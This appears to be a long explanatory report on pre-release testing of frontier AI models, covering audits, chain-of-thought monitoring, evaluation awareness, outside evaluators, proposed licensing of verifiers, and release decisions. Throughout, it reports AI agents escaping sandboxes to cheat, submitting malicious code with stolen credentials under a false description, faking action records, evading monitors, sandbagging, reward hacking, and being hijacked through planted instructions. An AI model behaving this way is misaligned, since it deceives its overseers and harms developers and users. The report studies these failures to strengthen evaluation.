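The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, not only OpenAI. Anthropic has described agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

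However, strict isolation makes it harder to test how a model behaves. Deployed agents use live websites and exchange messages with real people. A sealed environment has to imitate these, and the model may detect from a flaw in the imitation that the situation is not real.

### Audits by other models, and the model's own reasoning

Developers increasingly use AI to test AI. In a typical automated audit, one model plays a customer or an employer and invents situations that might lead the model under test to misbehave. Another then grades the transcript. These audits can cover thousands of situations, including ones that human testers would not have thought of.

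The Hugging Face investigation shows the limits of using AI models as graders. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. One of these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious or deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

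A developer can reduce these problems by using another company's model as the auditor and by planting transcripts of known misconduct to see how many the auditor catches. People still need to read a sample of the transcripts themselves.

Auditors of either kind learn most from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In the Hugging Face case, this was the main evidence of motive, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and faking the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been so open because OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning. If a developer penalised suspicious thoughts during training, the model might learn to leave them out but keep behaving the same way.

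This source of evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects that such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. He accepts that, for now, a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

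### When the model recognises the test

Testers were already encountering evaluation awareness in 2025, when Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. This awareness can make a good test result much weaker evidence. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 100 test runs, the chance of a clean record is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, so a clean record would be excellent evidence that the model does not behave this way. If it recognises 95 of the runs, it might break the rule only in the other five, and the chance of a clean record rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%.

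Testers usually detect a model's awareness of being tested by searching its reasoning for remarks about it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the model recognised fewer tests or that it mentioned them less often. The rate rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra, which also writes down less of its thinking than earlier models did, as Transformer points out. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness. Its conduct scores are about the same as GPT-6 Astra's but are weaker evidence, because the model is better at recognising tests and its reasoning is harder to check.

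Models' awareness of being tested also makes one of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. After the breach, the company took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a second flag in the surrounding test software, where agents had no permission to go. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra never did.

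*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the setup looks contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. This weakens the result but doesn't invalidate it, because the model also left the flag alone when its reasoning did not mention grading. A fall from 48% to zero probably reflects some real change. But by then OpenAI was developing training aimed at each kind of misbehaviour in the breach. If Astra received any of that training, a test modelled on the breach would show that it worked in a familiar situation, but would give much less evidence about unfamiliar ones.

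Reasoning about grades, which OpenAI calls metagaming, is a broader problem than recognizing tests. In one example published by OpenAI, a model in a test about falsifying a survey tries to work out which answer will earn the highest reward, using "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. A model that behaves well to earn a high grade might stop when it concludes that nobody is grading it.

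When a model may suspect that it is being tested, its good results are less reliable than its bad ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes tests by Gray Swan in which models had opportunities to get a high score without doing the task. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time. Gemini's rate shows a tendency to cheat that its developer needs to address, whether or not the model suspected a test. Astra's rate may mean that it rarely cheats, or only that it rarely cheats when it suspects it is being tested for cheating.

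### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test might also deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. This threatens ability tests in particular. If a model hides what it can do in dangerous biology, its low score may allow the developer to release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

Testers can look for plans to underperform deliberately in the model's reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra was able to sandbag undetected when pushed. They can also give the model a little extra training on similar problems. If a few examples raise its score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already. A simpler check is to compare results on tests that should agree. If a model does well on hard problems but badly on easier ones of the same kind, testers have reason to investigate.

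Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biology capabilities gave conflicting results. Mowshowitz reports that the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's own tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another, SecureBio, found gains in some areas and losses in others. Mowshowitz infers that the model recognized it was being evaluated and held back. That is possible, but the evaluators used different tests, and refusals or small samples could produce the same pattern. Training the model a little on similar questions, then repeating the tests where its scores fell, would help to separate these explanations. Until then, it would be unwise to treat the lower scores as the limit of its abilities.

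### Comparing tests with real use

Testers can use real conversations to avoid some of the clues that reveal a test. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) explains that the company replays past conversations, with privacy protections, to see how a new model would respond. For coding agents, it simulates the responses of software tools so that nothing reaches a live system. Models were less likely to recognise these replays as evaluations.

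OpenAI could then compare its forecasts with what happened after release. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*, the company reported that its predictions were accurate for most of the risks it studied. The only forecast that was wrong by a factor of ten or more was for a form of reward hacking (getting credit without doing the task properly) in GPT-5.4, which OpenAI called "calculator hacking".

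Replaying past conversations gives better evidence about ordinary use than a contrived test can, because someone has checked the results against the outcome. But past conversations don't include the jobs people will give a more capable model, or anything too rare to appear in the sample. Replaying them one at a time also wouldn't have revealed what happened when 1,200 agents found the same message board.

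### What a clean result supports

If a model passes a good set of conduct tests, its developer can reasonably say that this version, with these tools and instructions, seldom misbehaved in situations like the ones tested. That is enough to rule out a fault as common as GPT-5.6 Sol's 48%, but not a rare one. An agent that does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without an incident (0.9999^1,000). If customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would cause about 100 incidents in that time.

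An internal trial provides evidence that no simulation can, because the model does real work and staff can see when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places closely monitored internal use between sandboxed research and release. An unsigned Agentpedia article (2026) reports that OpenAI once paused limited internal access to a model after it failed on long tasks, then added tests and monitoring. An internal trial has to last long enough to include such tasks, and it needs safeguards because a misbehaving model would be working on the company's real systems.

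Monitoring after release covers far more situations than any trial. OpenAI checks for signs of misalignment whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools, which could reveal faults too rare to show up in testing. This evidence comes too late for the original decision to release, but a developer that starts with a small group of customers can use it to decide whether to admit more.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, could help where the model's written reasoning is incomplete. If researchers find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies the recognition of a test, they can check whether it also appears in runs where the model wrote nothing about being tested. They can also suppress the pattern and repeat the conduct tests. If the model behaves just as well, its good score probably doesn't depend on recognizing that it is being tested, provided the researchers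 have found the right pattern and suppressed it without disturbing anything else.

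## Bringing in outside testers

A developer's own staff could run almost every test described so far, and they know the model best. But they work for the company that wants to release it, and the people who designed a safeguard may test it only against the attacks they planned for. Outside testers can help with both problems if the developer gives them enough access and time, and lets them publish what they find.

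### What outsiders have found

In July 2025 a team from CAISI, the American government's testing centre, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two previously unknown flaws. These looked useless at first because OpenAI's other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack required expertise in both conventional hacking and AI agents, and the team included experts in each. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so this is better evidence for outside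 testing in general than for testing before release.

Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions.

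An evaluator that works with several companies can also compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month.

### Governments and private evaluators

Government testers can use secret information. According to NIST, CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. An expert on foreign weapons programmes could therefore compare a model's answers with facts that the developer is not allowed to see.

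CAISI has completed at least 40 evaluations. Its budget of about $15 million would pay for roughly eight laboratory trials like METR's, which cost $1.9 million, so the centre must rely mostly on cheaper tests.

A government centre is also exposed to politics. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has no permanent legal standing and that its previous director, Collin Burns, was forced out after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up Anthropic equity to take the job, but White House officials were reportedly still worried about his connection to Anthropic. A strict rule against such ties would exclude many of the people best qualified to test frontier models, because they have worked for the companies that make them.

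Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, but it depends on American companies for access to many of them. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first submitting it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. American organisations had received access, and OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had not explained its decision when the article appeared.

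Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. The White House had asked both to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. On October 12 the British government announced that it would keep its early access after all, Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. AI minister Kanishka Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but cautioned that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent.

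Private evaluators depend on developers' goodwill too. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies volunteer access to their private models, "you have to stay on their good side". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* links this dependence to the short testing periods and limited access that evaluators accept.

### Which version, and how much access

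Developers often give outsiders a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training is finished. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors both early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. Testers can start sooner with the early copies, then check whether their findings still hold for the final ones.

The British institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI reported that its own campaign with external red-teamers confirmed the fix, but the public had to rely on the company's account of the released version.

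At the lowest level of access, testers can only send the model requests and read its answers. This is enough to look for jailbreaks, but to measure the model's full ability they need a version with its safeguards removed. To investigate why a model misbehaved, they also need its raw chain of thought, since customers may see only a summary of it or none of it.

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's written answers to questions about risk. METR still could not determine whether training was making models better behaved or only better at evading monitoring. It said that answering this question requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations do not provide.

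A developer can also open its records. For METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, written answers and interviews with key employees. The critique was particularly useful because METR could see from it where the company's own staff had doubts.

Developers have a legitimate reason to limit this access, because each new person or organisation that holds sensitive information is another target for thieves. METR's *Updates* discloses that in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

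### What testers can do in a week

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the access times that companies and evaluators have published. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. Many companies publish no times, so the examples below may not be typical.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Documented time |
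|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
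| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks and testing methods. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close.

Three days is long enough to run existing tests and look for jailbreaks, but not to develop new experiments. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop.

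Limits on use can further reduce how much testing fits into a short period. Axios reports that testers often share a single, rate-limited connection to the model. Suppose a connection handles a million tokens a minute and four testers share it equally. One attempt at The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network, can use 100 million tokens, which would take one tester 400 minutes. Ten attempts run back to back would take almost three days.

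Building harder tests is also expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a cyber benchmark based on serious, unpublished flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market for such information, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

Outside testing can fail to produce a usable result even when the developer cooperates and the test is well established. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400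 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it was less independent than readers might assume.

### Evaluators inside the company

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before outside evaluation usually begins. One response is to put evaluators inside the company for months so they can follow its work between releases.

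Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

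METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that big banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure, while six people would struggle just to keep up with a frontier developer's documents. That is a good reason not to treat METR's silence on a subject as reassurance. Six people can still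 investigate a few important claims thoroughly, particularly if they choose the claims themselves.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

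Apollo's published terms for its work at OpenAI, discussed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how much a contract can restrict an embedded evaluator. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It may not publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

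Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

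The approval rule is more damaging than the missing Slack access. Evaluators need to hear from employees who think managers are ignoring a danger, but those employees may stay silent if the company will know about the conversation. Even so, this arrangement gives evaluators much better access than a week of sending requests to a finished model.

### Who pays, and who may publish

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It lists foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times CAISI's budget, though donors may pay the money over several years. METR still relies on developers for access and significant free use of their models.

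Many other evaluators sell their services to developers, and a firm that wants another contract has a reason to soften its findings. Paid tests can still be honest, though, and a specialist firm may do better work than an unpaid volunteer.

Publication terms can weaken even an evaluator that takes no money. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic has improved on these terms by giving up its veto over the embedded METR team's reports and keeping only a right to make narrow redactions.

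### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

All these arrangements are voluntary. The FRONTIER Act, which is still before a House committee, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security describing its testing methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers fix problems, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that the plan was adequate and the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

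An IVO would have a right of access to systems, staff and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft that officials had never seen. If it decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to issue another report. However, the bill would not require an IVO's approval for each release, so a company could launch a model between reports.

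The rules on payment are weaker. Each developer would choose and hire its own IVO, and the IVO section of Obernolte's bill doesn't ban financial ties between the two or payment that depends on the result. The bill does ban both for a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing funding, and could include similar bans for IVOs in those rules.

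The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it failed to follow the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

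This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to recommend more fixes than necessary to protect themselves. The licence matters more because the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it.

Supporters prefer licensing to detailed testing rules because IVOs could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, and Fathom, a nonprofit that has long promoted the idea, both make this argument. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Otherwise, officials could do little if an IVO found serious weaknesses and the developer was slow to fix them.

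### Choosing a lenient evaluator

A developer that can choose among evaluators can benefit from shopping around even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of approving a doubtful model. A developer that must accept the first verdict has a 20% chance of approval, but one that can try all five and publish only the best result has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5). Over time, lenient evaluators would also win more business, which would give stricter ones a reason to relax their standards.

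One remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on AI, from which an independent board would pay the evaluators. No evaluator would then depend on a single client's fees. But developers could still pick lenient evaluators if they were allowed to choose, and could hinder strict ones if they controlled access to their systems. The board would also need protection from the few large companies that supplied most of its money.

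If a regulator assigned evaluators at random, developers could not shop around for one. But few organisations can test frontier models, and their skills differ, so a random draw might send a cybersecurity firm to judge a biological risk. New evaluators would also spend part of a short testing period learning how the company's systems work, and each change of evaluator would give more people access to its secrets. The regulator could reduce mismatches by drawing only from evaluators qualified in the relevant field, though the draw would not be very random if only two qualified.

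Public ratings of evaluators would let good ones build a reputation, but it is hard to know what to rate. Disasters are too rare to provide a track record. If a careless evaluator approves ten models that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens and its record stays perfect. Ratings by developers would reward leniency, and ratings based on the number of flaws found would reward trivial findings. It would be better to give several evaluators the same model with planted faults and score them on what they find. But this would only measure skill at finding the kinds of fault the organisers had thought of, and evaluators might try harder if they knew it was a test.

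The remedies work better together. Assigning evaluators at random from a qualified list and paying them from a common fund would remove most of the reward for leniency, and testing them with planted faults would help decide who belongs on the list. None of this helps if the developer can still restrict access so much that evaluators can't find important faults.

### Judging whether an outside test was serious

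A reader of a system card can ask:

1. Did the testers examine the version that customers received, with its final safeguards? If the developer changed something after a bad result, did the same testers check the fix?
2. Does the access match the claim? A claim about what the model can do requires tests with safeguards removed, and a claim about its motives requires its reasoning and records of its actions.
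3. How many working days did the testers have with a functioning connection, and how many attempts could they make? Anything much shorter than 20 business days needs an explanation, especially for a model with new abilities.
4. Who decided what to test, and could the testers follow up on something unexpected?
5. Could they speak privately to employees whom the company had not selected?
6. Who chose and paid the testers, and do they hope for more work or free computing from the same company? Did the developer hire other evaluators whose results it left out?
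7. Could the developer block an unfavourable conclusion? Does the report list what the testers asked for and did not get?
8. Did the results arrive early enough to change the decision to release?

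## Deciding to release, restrict or withhold

The results of these tests do not add up to a single score. A model might give novices a lot of help with biology, resist 300 hours of jailbreak attempts, and occasionally delete files it should have kept. According to Ziosi and colleagues, risk managers usually compare the estimated risk with a limit they set beforehand, and if the risk is too high, they reduce it and compare again. AI developers can often reduce the risk by limiting who uses the model and what they can do with it, so they rarely have to choose between full release and no release.

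### Options between full release and none

| Option | What the developer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Added safeguards | Releases the model to everyone, with filters, monitoring or stricter refusals | Someone finds a jailbreak |
| Fewer features | Releases the model without the tools or functions that make it dangerous | Customers connect their own tools |
| Vetted users first | Checks who wants access and why before granting it | Thieves take over an approved account |
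| Delay | Keeps outsiders waiting until it has met a stated condition | The company relaxes the condition under pressure |
| Internal use only | Lets employees use the model but nobody else | The model misbehaves on the company's own systems |

The best option depends on which tests went badly. If a model has a dangerous ability but its safeguards held up, the developer can reasonably release it with those safeguards. If experts broke the safeguards in an afternoon, limiting access to vetted users makes more sense, because trustworthy users have no reason to attack them. But vetting does little if the model takes unauthorized actions on its own, since it may do so even with honest users. Keeping such a model internal isn't safe either, because it puts the model close to the company's most sensitive systems. The model needs more training, narrower permissions or closer monitoring before anyone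 relies on it.

Developers can combine these options, as Anthropic did by offering Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. Anyone may use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but the classifiers block riskier cybersecurity work.

Restrictions also burden honest users. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, and the filters sent some harmless questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz defends this arrangement on the grounds that Anthropic was never going to offer the public the same model without filters, so the realistic alternative was Opus 4.8 for every question. That is a good argument for a restricted release over none, as long as the restrictions work.

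A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all these options for that model.

### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Some developers set out their reasons for a release in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that safety cases for frontier AI typically use:

- An inability argument holds that the model can't do the dangerous thing. It depends on ability tests.
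- A control argument holds that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could do it. It depends on attacks on the safeguards.
- An alignment argument holds that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. It depends on conduct tests, and evaluation awareness makes these hard to trust.

An inability argument is enough to justify releasing Babel, the hypothetical translation model that can't do anything dangerous. Anthropic relied mainly on a control argument to justify releasing Fable 5 despite its hacking skill.

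Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of a long safety argument. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company has considered the right threats. Four further claims support the one about unnoticed misalignment. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests.

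Readers can dispute this kind of argument claim by claim, which is much easier than disputing a general assurance. They should also check whether several claims depend on the same assumption. For example, if the models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, its experience with earlier models and its latest alignment results could both be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the argument's limitations. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which deserves little weight when the question is whether to trust Claude.

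A safety case needs a margin for error, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and tests can miss them. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of tasks. The test might be off by 8 percentage points, and better tools might add another 10 points before the next assessment. In that case, the developer should add safeguards once a model scores 42%.

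When a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can assume the model has. In April 2026, Anthropic could not be confident that Mythos Preview fell below the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, so it applied the safeguards meant for models above that threshold.

Anthropic was less cautious about new kinds of weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for these, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Precaution was easy for known weapons because Anthropic already had the filters. It is much harder when the extra safeguards don't exist yet, and a developer in that position is under more pressure to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

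### A worked example

An example shows how much a test result should change the decision. Suppose 5% of models of a certain kind are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models and passes the other 855.

- After a fail, the chance that the model is dangerous is 40 ÷ (40 + 95), or about 30%.
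- After a pass, it is 10 ÷ (10 + 855), or about 1.2%.

A model that fails is therefore still more likely to be safe than dangerous, but whether to release it also depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm a dangerous model would do, and *L* the loss from withholding the model. The expected harm from release is *pH*, so withholding is better if *pH* is greater than *L*, that is, if *H* is greater than *L*/*p*. For withholding to be better, the harm has to exceed about 3.4 times the loss after a fail and about 87 times the loss after a pass.

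The test result should affect the decision only if the harm is between 3.4 and 87 times the cost of withholding. Below that range, the developer should release the model even if it fails, and above it, the developer should withhold the model even if it passes. If withholding costs $1 billion and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, passing this test doesn't justify release. The developer needs a better test, or safeguards that reduce the harm.

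Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Inputs | Chance of danger after a fail | Withhold after a fail if harm exceeds | Chance of danger after a pass | Withhold after a pass if harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | 3.4 × cost | 1.2% | 87 × cost |
| 1% of models are dangerous | 7.5% | 13 × cost | 0.2% | 447 × cost |
| 20% of models are dangerous | 67% | 1.5 × cost | 5.3% | 19 × cost |
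| Test catches 40% of dangerous models | 17% | 5.8 × cost | 3.4% | 30 × cost |
| Test catches 95% of dangerous models | 33% | 3 × cost | 0.3% | 343 × cost |
| Test flags 1% of safe models | 81% | 1.2 × cost | 1.1% | 95 × cost |
| Test flags 30% of safe models | 12% | 8.1 × cost | 1.5% | 68 × cost |

The share of models that are dangerous matters a great deal whether a model passes or fails, and developers know less about it than about any other input. The rate at which the test catches dangerous models matters mainly after a pass. Models that recognise tests or deliberately underperform lower this rate, which makes a pass much less reassuring. False alarms matter mainly after a fail, so a company that wants to release a model despite a failed test should show that the test often flags safe models.

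The same method can compare withholding with a restricted release. If withholding a model does 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 50, an unrestricted release after a failed test has an expected harm of about 14.8. Safeguards that prevent 95% of that harm but do 0.2 units of harm to honest users would bring the total to about 0.94, slightly better than withholding. If the safeguards prevent only 90%, the total is about 1.7, and withholding is clearly better. Red teams can rarely measure a safeguard precisely enough to tell 90% from 95%, so a developer in this position should usually wait.

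The example assumes that withholding prevents the harm, which may be false if a competitor is about to release a similar model. The downside of withholding is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that delaying releases would probably preserve the American lead over Chinese developers, although many people assume that American developers would lose ground. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back for longer, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from them.

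### Who signs

A company pays most of the cost of withholding its own model, but other people would suffer most of the harm from releasing it. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, withholding after a failed test is in its own interest only when the total harm exceeds 34 times the cost of withholding, rather than 3.4 times. It therefore matters who makes the decision and what they stand to gain from a launch.

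At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and colleagues criticise them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee in charge of the safety policy, then makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's latest risk report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's changelog. This gives the trust better information, but it is a much weaker power than being able to stop a release.

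Most companies explain less. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive dedicated to risk, three other companies scored 25%, and the rest scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision and who can veto it.

A company could fix much of this cheaply by naming the person who signs off on a release, making sure that person's pay doesn't depend on the launch date, and recording any specialist's objections. Outsiders could then learn after an accident whether someone had foreseen it.

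### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news, spam and impersonations, so it first published only a smaller version with less than a tenth as many weights. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

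Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* recalls that many people criticised OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as overcautious at the time. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz agrees that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless but considers the worry reasonable, because OpenAI didn't know what it had. A harmless outcome doesn't show that the decision was wrong. In the worked example, about 70% of the models that fail are safe, yet withholding a model that fails can still be right. The staged release also had little downside, and it let OpenAI look for misuse of the smaller versions before publishing the largest.

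In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and chose to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wanted to avoid setting off a race to build more powerful systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway, which one company could not have prevented by itself. The delay gave Anthropic more time to test its model but probably cost it billions of dollars. Amodei later said that waiting was probably the right decision but "not totally clear-cut".

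### Mythos Preview and Anthropic's own policy

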